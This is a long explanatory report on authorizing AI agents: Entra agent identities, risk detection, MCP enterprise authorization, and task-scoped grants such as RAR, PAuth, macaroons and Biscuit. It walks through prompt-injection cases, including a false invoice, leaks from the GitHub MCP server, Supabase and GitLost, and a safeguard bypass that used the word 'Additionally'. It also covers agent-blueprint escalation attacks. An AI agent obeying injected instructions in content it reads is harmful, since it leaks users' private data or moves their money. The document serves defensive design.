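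The flow does restrict how the agent gains permissions. According to EntraDiff's *Agent On Behalf Of Oauth Flow* (2026), which tracks an August revision of Microsoft's page, neither blueprints nor agent identities can open a sign-in page. They have to receive the user's token from another application, and an attempt to ask the user for consent returns an error. Someone must authorize the delegated permissions in advance. A prompt-injected agent therefore cannot use this flow to ask the employee for wider access in the middle of a task, though it could with MCP's step-up authorization.

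### An agent with its own identity

An agent that runs on a schedule, such as one that compiles a daily report, may have no signed-in user. It requests tokens as itself, and the agent identity becomes the subject. An interactive agent can also do this when it calls a service its users cannot reach directly.

Agent risk is the only condition an administrator can set for these identities, and blocking is the only response. Microsoft's *Target agent identities in Conditional Access policies* explains that "there's no interactive remediation possible." A person who triggers a rule can enter a code from their phone, but a background agent runs with no user present to do this.

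A company can still use a block to limit which agents get tokens. Microsoft suggests a rule that blocks all agent identities and then lists the approved ones as exceptions. Administrators can also label agents, for example by the sensitivity of the data they handle, and write one rule for everything with a given label. Microsoft recommends running a new rule in report-only mode first, since a mistake could stop every agent in the company.

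Once approved, an agent with its own identity can give people access they do not have themselves. SpecterOps' *Introducing Attack Path Management for Entra Agents in BloodHound Enterprise* describes agents that run with their creator's permissions. An employee who cannot open a file may be able to have such an agent read it, because Entra would check the identity behind the agent's request rather than the employee's permissions. The risk is greater if the agent does not require users to sign in, because anyone who finds its address can then use its access.

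### An agent with a user account

Some companies give an agent a user account like an employee's so that it can receive mail and join chats. When the agent uses this account, the account is the subject of the agent's tokens. A rule for all users doesn't cover the account, and neither does a rule for all agent identities, so a company that wants to block risky agents needs separate rules for agent identities and for agents' user accounts.

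Blocking was once the only response here too, and some copies of Microsoft's documentation still list no other. In the newer pages, an administrator can also limit an agent's account to devices that meet the company's security settings, or to an approved network. Both options depend on features in preview.

These responses suit agents that operate a desktop. Device checks currently work only on Windows 365 Cloud PCs for Agents, which are virtual machines offered by Microsoft. An agent that runs directly in the cloud has no device to check, so a device rule blocks it permanently unless the administrator limits the rule to agents on these machines. The checks can stop someone from using the agent's stolen credentials on another computer. They do not help with a false invoice, because the assistant would read it on the approved machine.

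### How Entra decides that an agent is risky

Entra's risk system first establishes a baseline of an agent's normal activity and then looks for departures from it. Microsoft lists six detections:

| Detection | What triggers it |
|---|---|
| Unfamiliar resource access | The agent tries to reach resources it does not usually use |
| Sign-in spike | The agent signs in more often than usual |
| Failed access attempt | The agent tries to reach resources it is not authorized to use, and fails |
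| Sign-in by risky user | The agent signs in on behalf of a user whom Entra considers risky |
| Confirmed compromised | An administrator marks the agent as compromised |
| Threat intelligence | The agent's activity matches an attack pattern known to Microsoft |

The fourth detection uses on-behalf-of sign-ins, but a rule based on the agent's risk cannot block them. If an attacker takes over an employee's account and uses the assistant, Entra may raise the assistant's risk level and block the tokens it requests as itself. To stop the attacker's on-behalf-of requests, the company needs a rule based on the employee's risk.

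Microsoft labels all six detections "offline", which its table gives as a type of detection. The label therefore seems to mean that Entra analyses activity afterwards instead of during the sign-in. If so, an agent can get a token and use it before Entra raises the agent's risk level. Datadog, which sells security monitoring, took the label to mean that the feature might not be switched on yet (*Entra Agent ID*, 2026), but that reading is less likely.

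Microsoft warns that Entra can list an agent as compromised and still issue tokens to it unless a rule blocks risky agents. The suggested rules block agent identities at high risk and agents' user accounts at medium or high risk. An administrator who suspects an attack can mark the agent as compromised, which sets its risk to high and triggers any such rule. Disabling the agent prevents all further sign-ins.

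### How long an issued token survives

Blocking an agent stops Entra from issuing new tokens, but a token issued earlier may keep working until it expires. In Compass Security's tests, agent tokens lasted 599 seconds (about 10 minutes) in one case and 1,199 seconds (about 20 minutes) in another. Token lifetimes may differ in other configurations.

Some services support continuous access evaluation, which lets them react to certain events in near real time instead of waiting for the token to expire. Microsoft's overview of agent policies does not list those services or confirm that a change in agent risk is one of the events. If a service lacks this support, the agent keeps its access during the delay before detection and then for the remaining life of the token. Ten minutes is enough for an assistant to forward a mailbox's most sensitive messages or pay an invoice.

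### Whether risk scoring detects prompt injection

None of the six detections mentions prompt injection. Microsoft's description of them gives no detection or false-alarm rates, and neither Compass Security nor Datadog measured any. These sources therefore give no basis for treating the risk level as a test for prompt injection.

An injected instruction that sends the assistant searching through unfamiliar services could trigger the first or third detection. An instruction to forward messages from the mailbox the assistant reads every day would look like normal use, because the assistant would need no new resource and might not need a new token. The listed detections do not examine the text an agent reads or the recipients of its messages. If the assistant is working for a signed-in user, as in the invoice example, an agent-risk rule would not apply even if the system detected something.

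Conditional Access also covers only services that use Entra for their tokens. It does not cover an agent's calls to a service with an API key, or the payment in the invoice example if the bank runs its own authorization server. It also does not apply in a company that uses security defaults, Entra's preset protections.

### What independent testers found

Compass Security tested agent identities for about two weeks, and its recorded attacks date from May 2026. The tester tried to assign 1,041 permissions across 79 services, of which Microsoft Entra blocked 97 and allowed 944. Compass judged that six of the allowed Microsoft Graph permissions could threaten a company's whole directory. For example, Entra blocked `Application.ReadWrite.All` but allowed `Application.ReadUpdate.All`, which also lets an agent add credentials to other applications.

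The tester also made about 460 attempts to change agent objects using different roles and permissions, and 60 succeeded. General application administrators could not control the agent objects, which limits the number of accounts an attacker could use. But owners of a blueprint could add credentials to it, and two of the attacks Compass demonstrated depended on controlling a blueprint's credentials.

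In the first attack, the attacker has taken over the account of a blueprint's owner. The attacker adds a secret to the blueprint, signs in as one of its agent identities, and uses that agent's role-assignment permission to make the stolen account a Global Administrator, with control over the whole directory. The agent in the demonstration already held a powerful permission, so an attacker would gain less from an agent that could only read invoices.

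The second attack is a form of consent phishing:

1. The attacker creates a blueprint in their own organisation and sends a consent link to an administrator in another.
2. The administrator approves the blueprint and the permissions it requests.
3. The attacker uses the blueprint's credentials to create a new agent identity in the victim's organisation.
4. The new agent inherits the approved permissions, which in the demonstration let the attacker add credentials to the victim's existing applications.

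Compass did not test Conditional Access, so it is unclear how much of either attack a rule would have stopped. According to Microsoft's documentation, Conditional Access does not apply when a blueprint obtains a token to create an agent, so it could not prevent the third step of the second attack. It does apply when the new agent requests a token for itself, so a rule that blocks everything except named agent identities should stop the attacker's new agent. If the administrator instead exempted the whole blueprint, the exemption would cover every agent created from it, including the attacker's.

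Datadog reached similar conclusions in July 2026. It found that an agent identity could still receive permissions to change the sign-in credentials of any user in the organisation. It also warns about blueprints published by other companies. The publisher keeps the credentials, which the customer cannot see or replace, so an attacker who breaks into the publisher can gain control of agents in every organisation that uses the blueprint. Datadog advises companies to create their own copy of a blueprint where possible, and otherwise to treat any permission they grant the blueprint as a permission granted to its publisher.

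### Enterprise-Managed Authorization

Entra can check a request only when it issues the token. Many MCP servers belong to other companies, such as Asana, that have their own authorization servers. An employer could let its staff connect to such a server or tell them not to, but the employee and the provider settled the details of access on the provider's consent page. Model Context Protocol lists the drawbacks for companies: employees had to authorize each server separately, security teams had no central record, and people could connect a personal account to a work tool by mistake.

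The Enterprise-Managed Authorization extension lets the employer's identity provider make this decision. Its stable release came on 18 June 2026, in an announcement by Carleton (2026), in *Enterprise-Managed Authorization*. Okta calls the underlying protocol Cross App Access. If the invoice assistant tracked its work in Asana, the connection would proceed as follows:

1. An administrator approves Asana's MCP server for the company and chooses which groups of employees may use it.
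2. An employee signs in to the AI application through the company's identity provider.
3. The application asks the identity provider for permission to connect to Asana on the employee's behalf. The identity provider checks the employee's groups and role and any conditional access rules.
4. If the rules allow it, the identity provider issues an Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant (ID-JAG), a signed statement that identifies the employee to Asana's authorization server.
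5. The application sends the ID-JAG to Asana's authorization server and receives an access token for the MCP server in return.

The third and fourth steps use the token exchange standard, RFC 8693, and the fifth uses a related standard, RFC 7523, according to MCP Directory's *MCP Enterprise-Managed Authorization, Explained (2026)*. The employee sees only the company's normal sign-in page, not Asana's consent page, and the server is already connected when the employee first opens the application.

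The tool provider still issues the access token, so it can limit the token's scopes and refuse individual calls. It has to trust the employer's identity provider to identify the employee.

Okta was the only identity provider supported at launch. Anthropic's Claude applications and Microsoft's Visual Studio Code supported the extension as clients, and Asana, Atlassian, Canva, Figma, Granola, Linear and Supabase supported it on their servers. Anthropic's *Centrally manage authorization for MCP connectors* describes the company's version as a beta for business customers.

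### What changes when the consent page disappears

The extension removes a decision that many employees would have made by habit. It also makes the administrator's choice matter more, because a server approved with broad scopes becomes available to everyone in the chosen groups, including people who would never have connected it themselves. Their agents can then read the server's content, including any injected instructions.

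Access also becomes easier to withdraw. When an employee leaves, the company removes them from the identity provider, and the application can no longer obtain a new ID-JAG for them. An access token already issued may still work after that, but Anthropic points out that administrators can shorten token lifetimes without inconveniencing anyone, since the application can renew a token without prompting the employee.

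Administrators can also require Claude to connect to a server only through the identity provider, which stops an employee from linking a personal account. This setting restricts Claude, not the server, so if the server's provider still offers its ordinary consent page to the company's accounts, an attacker could register another application and send an employee to that page.

The identity provider decides whether to allow access based on the employee and the server, before the agent has read anything. An assistant approved for Asana receives the same token whether the employee asked it to update a task or it read an email containing instructions to copy the company's plans into a public project.

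## Misuse of a valid token within its scope

In the invoice example, an attack can succeed even though the bank runs every check it has. Suppose a supplier is owed $100, and an attacker emails the user a copy of the supplier's invoice with an added line: the supplier has changed banks, and assistants should pay the new account. The user asks the assistant to pay the invoice. The assistant reads the email, takes the attacker's account for the supplier's, and sends the bank this request:

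```http
POST /payments HTTP/1.1
Host: payments.bank.example
Authorization: Bearer eyJhbG...

{"payee_account": "[the attacker's account]", "amount": "100.00"}
```

| What the bank needs to know | What it finds |
|---|---|
| Did its authorization server issue the token, and is the token still valid? | Yes |
| Is the bank's payments service the token's audience? | Yes |
| Does the token's scope cover payments? | Yes, through `payments.write` |
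| Is there enough money, and is the payment within the customer's daily limit? | Yes |
| Did the user mean to pay this account? | The bank cannot tell |

The bank would get the same results if the request named the real supplier. The scope covers only the action, which Sharma and colleagues call the operator, and not its operands, which here are the payee and amount. In their simulated attacks, every call that kept the operator but changed the amount or recipient passed a scope check. This result follows from the definition of a scope, so it does not measure how often attackers hijack an agent.

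A bank could offer narrower scopes, such as `transfer_up_to_500`, but Sharma and colleagues argue that this does not solve the problem because the bank would need a separate scope for every combination of payee and amount range. No fixed scope could express "a quarter of my Citi balance", because that amount depends on the balance at another bank when the agent makes the call. A $500 cap would also let an agent pay $499 when the user asked for $100.

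Surapani and colleagues distinguish the record of who delegated authority from the record of where the content behind an action came from. A token carries only the record of delegation.

Attackers are already trying to get agents to make payments. SecurityWeek's *Prompt Injection Attacks Trick AI Agents Into Making Crypto Payments* reports that the security company Zscaler found two campaigns on live websites, one of which hid a payment scam behind API documentation. But the best-documented demonstrations involve private data.

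### A public issue that exposed private repositories

GitHub hosts code in public and private repositories. Anyone can open an issue, normally a bug report or a request, on a public repository. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (May 2025) showed how an issue could make an agent publish private data.

The test account had a public repository containing a Pac-Man game, and several private ones. The researchers opened an issue on the game complaining that its author was not widely recognised. In the issue, which Willison quotes in *GitHub MCP Exploited*, they asked the reader to go through the README files of all the author's repositories. The user then asked Claude Desktop, running Claude 4 Opus, to look at the game's open issues. The agent followed the instructions in the issue and opened a pull request, a proposed change that anyone could read. It contained the names of private projects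 and the user's salary and plan to move to South America.

Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call by default, so the attack works only if the user approves calls without reading them or has chosen "Always Allow". Invariant Labs says many users choose that setting, though DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* presents this as the researchers' suspicion.

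The heise online article *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains that the server worked on the user's account and could therefore reach the private repositories. A token limited to the game's repository would have stopped the leak, and one with read-only access to every repository would have blocked the pull request. Either would have been enough, because the user had only asked it to read some issues.

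### A support ticket that exposed a table of secrets

Supabase provides databases for software developers. *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* (Willison, 2025) describes an attack that General Analysis devised against a developer who keeps customers' support tickets in a Supabase database. The developer asks Cursor, a coding assistant, to list the latest tickets. One ticket contains instructions for the assistant to read the `integration_tokens` table and add its contents to the ticket as a new message, where the attacker can read them.

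According to Willison, the assistant used the `service_role` database role, which is exempt from row-level security, the rules that decide which rows each user may see. Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) replies that MCP does not bypass these rules, but acknowledges that the server in this case ran with higher privileges. The accounts are consistent because the rules were in force but did not apply to that role.

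Limiting the assistant to one project, an option Supabase already offered, would not have helped if the tickets and the secrets were in the same project. Supabase's read-only mode would have stopped the assistant from copying the secrets into the ticket. A credential for the tickets table alone would have kept the assistant from accessing the secrets. In September 2025, Supabase said it planned to add tokens with permissions for particular tools and data. It also said that no one had reported a customer data leak through MCP.

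### GitLost

In July 2026, Noma Security published GitLost, an attack on GitHub Agentic Workflows, a preview product that runs an AI agent automatically when something happens in a repository. According to InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026), the workflow started when someone assigned an issue. It read the issue and posted a comment in reply, and it could also read other repositories in the organisation.

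The researchers wrote a GitHub issue that looked like a note from a vice-president of sales. One of its questions was a request for the README file of a private repository, and the agent posted the file in a public comment. GitHub's safeguards had blocked the request until the researchers put the word "Additionally" in front of it.

Noma Security's GitLost demonstration required more than opening an issue and waiting, although Noma said that was all an attacker needed to do. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) notes that the researchers attacked their own repositories. mcp.directory's *GitLost* reports that they also assigned the issue themselves and supplied a token that reached more repositories than the workflow's settings declared. Developers objected that GitHub was not to blame for a token the researchers had chosen to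 make so broad. That is a fair objection to calling GitLost a flaw in GitHub, but other organisations may also use one broad token for convenience.

A token limited to the workflow's own repository would have prevented the leak. The token was already read-only, but this didn't stop the leak because the agent's comments went out through a separate component. GitHub's *Example* explains that a workflow must declare every kind of write in advance and that GitHub blocks any others. This workflow had declared that it would post comments, and according to mcp.directory, nothing checked whether a comment contained text from another repository.

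The Next Web's *'GitLost'* reports that Noma Security proposed a warning in GitHub's documentation about sharing keys between repositories, because the problem had no code fix. GitHub had not added the warning when the article appeared.

### Limits a provider can add inside a scope

A provider can restrict an agent's actions even when the token's scope permits them. The table applies the main options to the four attacks. The entries are inferences from how each attack worked, not test results.

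| Control | False invoice | GitHub, 2025 | Supabase, 2025 | GitLost, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to one repository, folder or project | No effect | Stops it | No effect within one project | Stops it |
| Read-only mode | Stops all payments | Stops the pull request | Stops the copy into the ticket | Already on, did not help |
| Spending limit | Stops only larger sums | Not relevant | Not relevant | Not relevant |
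| Confirmation on the provider's page | Works if the user notices the payee | Works if the user reads the text | Works if the user reads the text | Works only if the workflow waits for a person |
| Alert on unusual activity | May flag a new payee | May flag the private reads | May flag the secrets table | May flag the private read |
| Hiding text from outsiders | Also hides real invoices | Stops it | Also hides real tickets | Depends on who opened the issue |

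Limiting a token to a single repository works well against the two GitHub attacks, but someone has to know in advance which repositories the agent will need. Invariant Labs considers such tokens too rigid and recommends a rule that lets an agent use any one repository per session. Its software enforces this rule on the agent's side, and the company argues that changes to GitHub's servers cannot fix the problem. But the rule only compares the repository names in successive calls, and GitHub receives those names too, so it could apply a similar rule for each token. Wherever it runs, the rule would also stop an agent from comparing code in two repositories when the user wants that.

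Defaults can undo these limits. According to GitHub, the setting in Agentic Workflows that lists allowed repositories covers everything the token can reach unless the team narrows it. A team that keeps the default relies entirely on having chosen a narrow token.

According to GitHub, read-only mode on its MCP server lets an agent read issues, pull requests and code but not push changes. Users can also enable only the tools they need. In the 2025 attack, an agent with only the tools for reading issues would have had no tool for opening a pull request. GitHub (2026) has since made the server filter tools automatically according to the token's permissions.

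The user switches on read-only mode or a tool list through a header that the client sends to GitHub's remote server. The header doesn't narrow the token, so an agent that can run commands and find its own token might call GitHub without the header. A narrower token would limit the agent however it called GitHub.

### Payment limits and confirmation

A spending limit caps the loss from one false payment, but an attacker can stay below it. SC Media reports that Zscaler found campaigns that used related websites to request small payments from agents, such as fees to settle copyright disputes or download market analyses. A daily limit restricts repeated small payments from one account, but Surapani and colleagues list limits on the combined effect of many permitted calls among the main unsolved problems. Lower limits also make the bank refuse genuine invoices more often.

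The bank can instead hold a payment and ask the user to approve it on the bank's own page, which the assistant cannot change. The page would show the payee and amount from the actual request. The user still has to notice that the account is wrong, which is hard to do from an account number alone. The page would be more useful if it also showed the account holder's name and whether the user had paid that account before.

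Asking about every payment would weaken this protection, because users read frequent prompts less carefully. Supabase recommends that users keep approval on in the agent's software but warns about text that runs off the screen. A bank could ask only about new payees, so the false invoice would trigger a prompt but a regular supplier's monthly bill would not. An assistant paying a new supplier overnight would then have to wait until the user woke up. An approval that names one payee and one amount is close to a grant for a single transaction.

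### Unusual activity and leaked secrets

Instead of asking the user, a provider can look for calls that do not fit the agent's normal work. For automated workflows, mcp.directory recommends an alert whenever an agent reads a repository other than the one that triggered it. This alert would cover GitLost, and a similar one could have caught the 2025 attack, but it would go off constantly for an agent that maintains several repositories. At the bank, a first payment to a new supplier looks much like a first payment to an attacker. An alert read an hour later is too late to stop a public comment, so the provider has to hold flagged calls to prevent the damage, which delays legitimate calls too.

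Passwords and access keys are easier to detect because many have recognisable formats. GitHub (2025) began scanning inputs to its remote MCP server's tools for secrets in August 2025, at first only for public repositories. It blocks calls that contain secrets, though most users can override the block. GitHub now also protects private repositories covered by its paid security product, and blocks secrets in the tools' responses.

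GitHub acknowledges that the scan does not stop leaks of other data. The scan would have missed the user's salary in the 2025 attack and the README file in GitLost. A similar scan at Supabase might have caught the contents of `integration_tokens`, since that table held credentials.

### Filtering what the agent reads

A provider can also keep an attacker's text from reaching the agent. In December 2025, GitHub introduced a lockdown mode that limits what the agent sees in public repositories to content from people with push access (permission to change the code) (GitHub, 2025). If anyone else wrote an issue or pull request, the tool for reading it returns an error. Tools that read comments and reviews omit those from people without push access. Private repositories are unaffected. In the 2025 attack, lockdown mode would have withheld the malicious issue if the attacker had no push access.

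Lockdown mode stops an agent from reading what the public writes, so GitHub recommends turning it off for workflows that sort new issues, detect spam or build public dashboards. It can also block trusted authors. Classmethod's *Reducing Prompt Injection Risk with GitHub MCP Lockdown Mode* (August 2026) describes a test on a repository where the tester was not a collaborator. The server withheld a stranger's issue, as intended, but also withheld one from an author who should have had push access. The error message suggests that the tester's token could not look up other people's permissions. If so, the mode mainly suits maintainers working on their own repositories.

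Agentic Workflows has a more flexible filter with four levels of trust. The strictest level lets the agent see only merged code and pull requests, and the loosest lets it see everything except content from blocked users. Public repositories default to a level that allows content from owners, members and collaborators. Private repositories have no filter by default. A team can lower the level for one workflow, and a maintainer can approve a single issue by adding a label. GitHub suggests the looser levels for sorting community issues and detecting spam, so the filter gives less protection to agents that read more text from strangers.

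According to mcp.directory, this filter was active during the GitLost demonstration. But GitHub trusts content from a repository's owner, and the researchers owned the repositories. If they opened the issue from the owner's account, it would have counted as trusted, so the demonstration does not show that the filter would have let a stranger's issue through.

GitHub's MCP server also removes invisible characters, unsafe HTML and hidden text in code blocks before passing content to the model. This has little effect on legitimate users, who rarely need text they cannot see. It does not stop a request written in ordinary visible text, like the one in GitLost.

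Other providers are less able to filter by author, because support tickets come from customers and many invoices come from people outside the user's organisation. If the mail provider hid messages from unknown senders, the assistant would miss every new supplier's first bill. Supabase tried adding warnings to query results to stop the model from following instructions in them, and experimented with classifiers to spot dangerous content. It found that these measures reduced the risk but did not eliminate it, and now advises developers never to connect agents to production data. Following that advice protects customers' records but prevents developers from using the agent to answer current tickets.

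### When one provider sees both ends

In both GitHub attacks, the agent read a private repository and then published the contents in a public one. GitHub hosted both repositories, so it could see where the data came from and where it was going. It could therefore also enforce an information-flow policy, a rule about where data from a given source may go.

GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes how such a policy could work in Agentic Workflows. Data from a private repository carries a tag naming that repository, and an agent can read the data only if its own label includes the same tag. The agent can then write only to places whose labels include the tag. A public issue doesn't have the tag, so GitHub would block the comment in GitLost without judging whether the request was malicious or what the comment meant.

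The same rule would have blocked the pull request in the 2025 attack, had it applied to that agent. GitHub Next says Agentic Workflows tracks these flows but does not yet block them. Blocking them would also stop an agent with access to private code from writing public release notes about it, unless a person published the notes or the team made an exception.

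## Grants limited to one task or transaction

The scope `payments.write` doesn't specify a payee or an amount, so the bank has no approved values to check against when a false invoice leads to a payment. A grant for a single transaction would specify both. *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (RFC 9396; Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, 2023) already defines a format for such a grant, the `authorization_details` parameter, which an application can send instead of a scope or alongside one.

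### A grant for one payment

This request, modelled on an example in the standard, asks for permission to pay the supplier's $100 invoice:

```json
[
  {
    "type": "payment_initiation",
    "locations": ["https://payments.bank.example"],
    "actions": ["initiate"],
    "creditorName": "[the supplier]",
    "creditorAccount": {"accountNumber": "[the supplier's account]"},
    "instructedAmount": {"amount": "100.00", "currency": "USD"}
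  }
]
```

1. The assistant sends this object to the bank's authorization server, which MUST refuse it if the type is unknown or a field is missing, unknown or invalid.
2. The bank's consent page shows the payee and the amount, and the user approves or refuses. The user may also add a value, such as the account to pay from.
3. The authorization server puts the approved object in the access token, or supplies it when the payments service asks about the token.
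4. The payments service compares each payment order with the object.

A hijacked assistant cannot use this token to pay a different account. But nothing in the object limits how many times the assistant may pay the supplier, so the bank has to set that limit.

The grant protects the user only if its values are correct. The assistant learns the payee from the invoice, so a false invoice would lead it to request a grant for the attacker's account. The assistant also supplies the payee's name, so a consent page that only repeats what the assistant sent could show the supplier's name above the attacker's account number. The bank can prevent this by looking up the account holder.

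Lodderstedt and colleagues let each provider define what most fields mean, so there is no standard way to decide whether one grant is wider than another, or for an agent to find out which fields to send to an unfamiliar bank. In *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling*, Zehavi (2026) proposes that providers publish machine-readable descriptions of their types. The February version also lets a service that refuses a call return a ready-made object for the application's next request. This would help an agent that is new to the bank, but if the bank copied the values from the refused call, it would put the attacker's account into the new request.

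### Values that appear during the task

The user can approve a value only once it is known. Suppose the user asks an agent to pay a quarter of their Citi credit card balance from their Chase account. The agent has to read the balance, work out the amount and then send the user to Chase to approve that amount. A longer task may need a new approval for every computed value.

One rich authorization request can contain several objects, so a user could approve payments to three named suppliers on a single page. Sharma and colleagues argue that these requests amount to confirming every call. Their argument holds for values that other services supply during the task, but it overstates the problem when the user knows the values from the start.

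Of the 100 tasks in the benchmark, 44 needed at least three tool calls and 26 needed at least five. Some of these calls only look up information, so a provider could allow them under an ordinary read scope. For the other calls, users would still get prompts to check intermediate figures they never chose.

### How PAuth derives the expected call

Sharma and colleagues propose PAuth (Precise Task-Scoped Implicit Authorization), in which the user approves the task instead of each call. Each server independently determines which calls the task requires and checks the agent's calls against them.

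The main example adds a condition to the Citi task. If the user's Citi credit card balance is over $1,000, the agent must pay a quarter of it from the user's Chase bank account.

1. The user signs the text of the task, so the agent cannot alter it. Both banks receive the text, along with the account numbers.
2. A language model at Chase translates the task into a short program in a restricted form of Python. If the program breaks the restrictions, Chase tries again up to twice. If it still has no valid program, it authorizes no calls for the task.
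3. Ordinary software, without a language model, discards everything in the program that does not affect Chase's own call. Sharma and colleagues call the result a slice.
4. The software turns the slice into rules and checks the agent's calls against them.

Chase never runs the program. In simplified notation, its slice is:

```text
let bal = Citi.getBalance("Me@Citi")
assert bal > 1000
Chase.transfer("Me@Chase", "Citi@Chase", bal / 4)
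```

Chase now expects a payment to Citi of a quarter of the balance, but it doesn't know the balance and cannot rely on the agent to report it. Citi therefore returns the balance in an envelope, a signed record that ties a value to the call that produced it:

```text
value:      1200
source:     Citi.getBalance("Me@Citi")
signed by:  Citi
```

The agent cannot forge this record without Citi's private key. When the agent orders the payment, its software attaches the envelope. Chase checks the signature, takes 1,200 as the balance, confirms that it exceeds 1,000 and divides it by four. It then compares the result and the expected recipient with the agent's call.

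| The agent's call to Chase | Result |
|---|---|
| Pay $300 to Citi, with Citi's signed balance | Chase makes the payment |
| Pay $301 to Citi | Chase asks the user |
| Pay $300 to John | Chase asks the user |
| Pay $300 to Citi, with a balance that Citi did not sign | Chase drops the call |

Chase asks the user a specific question, such as whether to transfer $301 to Citi. The user can still approve, so "blocked" in the PAuth results generally means that the server would have asked the user for approval.

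The same method works for longer chains. In one shopping task, the user wants the cheapest item under $80 and gives the shop's account number but no exact price. The bank accepts the payment only if the shop's envelopes show that the item cost less than the limit, that the agent added it to the cart, and that the cart total matches the payment.

### What AuthBench tested

To test PAuth, Sharma and colleagues built a benchmark, AuthBench. They adapted tasks from AgentDojo, a framework for testing agents against prompt injection, and added five shopping tasks. PAuth accepted all 100 benign tasks without prompting the user and blocked all 634 adversarial calls. The results were the same whether the tools ran inside one program or as separate MCP servers communicating over a network.

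The perfect score on benign tasks depends on how the researchers worded them. With the original wording, PAuth accepted 71 tasks and would have asked the user about the other 29, which left out a value or referred to something outside the text. The researchers rewrote these 29 to include the missing details, for example by adding the new amount to a request to update next month's rent payment. The 71% acceptance rate is probably the better guide to how PAuth would handle instructions people write themselves, although it also comes from benchmark tasks.

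The 634 adversarial calls included calls with altered values, calls to tools the task did not need, and attempts to skip a condition. Sharma and colleagues do not report how many there were of each, so it is unclear how many kept the permitted operator and changed only its operands, the calls a scope cannot stop. A well-chosen scope could often block calls to tools the task did not need, so the total does not measure how much protection PAuth adds to good scopes.

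PAuth accepts only calls that match its rules, and the researchers designed the adversarial calls to deviate from the task, so it is less surprising that PAuth blocked them all. They do not describe a test in which the agent repeats a correct call. The published checks do not count how often a call matches a rule, so a hijacked agent might be able to pay the $300 twice unless Chase guards against duplicates.

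Sharma and colleagues report that four language models correctly translated every task they received, but only GPT-4.1 received all the tasks. GPT-5-Mini, Gemini-3-Flash-Preview and Sonnet-4.5 received subsets. Translation cost between $0.002 and $0.038 per task on average, and each server incurs this cost separately.

Two of the researchers inspected the slices for all 100 tasks and found no errors, but one published slice looks wrong. In that task, the user has moved and wants the standing order for rent to go to a new landlord. The bank's slice searches for an order that already pays the new landlord's account, so the bank would have questioned the correct update unless the test account contained such an order.

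### What PAuth takes for granted

Sharma and colleagues assume that the user's task is unambiguous. They treat vague instructions as a separate problem, which an agent can reduce by restating the task and asking the user to confirm it.

In the invoice example, the task "Pay the invoice in my email" does not name a payee. The mail provider could sign an envelope for the message, but a language model would have to find the account number in its text, and PAuth treats a language model's output as a value no server can predict. The bank would therefore ask the user about the payment. The agent could avoid that question by reading the email first and rewriting the task with the account number highlighted for the user to confirm. Either way, the user would see the attacker's account before any money moved, but would have to recognise that it was wrong.

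PAuth also relies on each server's language model to translate the task correctly. Sharma and colleagues argue that a bad translation would almost always cause an unnecessary question, because a mistaken rule is very unlikely to contain an attacker's account number by chance. This argument covers wrong values but not missing conditions. If Chase's model left out the $1,000 condition and the balance was $800, Chase would accept a $200 payment that the user had not authorized.

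According to Sharma and colleagues, nobody can attack this model through prompt injection because it has no access to outside data. However, the model also reads descriptions of the tools on all connected servers, which arrive through a proxy that PAuth does not trust. The user's signature protects the task text, but Sharma and colleagues describe no signature on the tool descriptions. A malicious server might therefore be able to influence another server's translation.

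The servers also have to see the user's full task, which OAuth does not require. Sharma and colleagues consider this disclosure unavoidable, because a server cannot check whether the agent is following a task that the server has not seen. In their prototype, the proxy sends the full task to every connected server, including those the task does not involve. If the user asked an agent to pay a clinic and email a relative about the diagnosis, the bank and any connected shop would learn the diagnosis.

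### Credentials that a holder can only narrow

A main agent may give part of its task to a sub-agent. With ordinary OAuth, the main agent can share its own token with the sub-agent or ask the authorization server for a narrower one. Some other credentials let the main agent make a narrower copy itself, without contacting the server.

The 2014 paper *Macaroons* introduced a credential of this kind. Anyone who holds a macaroon can add conditions to it, called caveats. Each caveat changes a tag at the end, which the holder computes with an HMAC, a cryptographic checksum that requires a key:

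```text
tag 0 = HMAC(bank's secret key, macaroon's identifier)
tag 1 = HMAC(tag 0, "payee is the supplier")
tag 2 = HMAC(tag 1, "amount is at most $100")
```

The sub-agent receives the identifier, the caveats and tag 2. It can add another caveat by using tag 2 as the next key. To remove the $100 limit, it would need tag 1, which it cannot work out from tag 2. The bank knows the secret key, so it can recompute the tags and check that the payment satisfies every caveat.

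An assistant could give the sub-agent that reads email a macaroon valid only for reading, so an injected instruction could not make the sub-agent send a message. But a macaroon's caveats contain fixed values, as Sharma and colleagues point out, so they cannot express a limit such as a quarter of a balance that nobody has looked up yet.

A service needs the secret key to check a macaroon, and anyone with that key can also forge one. Biscuit, a newer token format, uses public-key signatures instead, so a service can check a token without being able to create one. Each holder adds a block with further restrictions, written in the logic language Datalog.

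*AIP* describes the Agent Identity Protocol, which uses Biscuit tokens for chains of agents. The protocol adds a way to look up an agent's identity and a header for sending the token to MCP servers. In one example, a user's system lets a coordinating agent search and send email for 30 minutes, with a budget of $5. The coordinating agent gives a research agent only the search tool and $1 of the budget. If an agent tries to add tools, raise the budget or extend the expiry time, the token fails verification.

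The budget written in the token is only a limit. The server doesn't track spending, so the software that runs the agents has to add up what they spend.

In the paper's tests, the protocol rejected six kinds of attack, such as altering a token or presenting an expired one, in all 100 attempts at each. An ordinary signed token also stopped four of the six. The other two broke the protocol's own rules, which limit the length of the delegation chain and require a stated reason for each delegation. The paper does not claim that the protocol stops an agent from misusing authority within its scope. For example, a false invoice would still work if the token allowed payments to any account.

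Macaroons seem able to express time and budget limits, although the paper argues that they cannot. Madden's slides (2024) list expiry times among the caveats that macaroons can carry, and Sharma and colleagues give a $100 limit as an example. Biscuit's clearer advantage is that services can check its tokens without sharing a secret.

### Delegation recorded as a relationship

A provider can also keep the details of a delegation in its own records instead of in a token. *Overlaying Governance* proposes this for systems that use relationship-based access control, in which permissions follow from connections between people and resources. For example, a person can open a document if they own it or belong to a group that can read it.

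The paper adds agents and delegations to these records. An employee could give an email agent access to her mailbox that applies only while the agent operates inside the company network. The agent could pass part of that authority to another agent. Another kind of record limits which resources a delegation covers, so that an agent might edit proposals but not budgets. Both the delegation and the organisation's existing rules must allow each request the agent makes.

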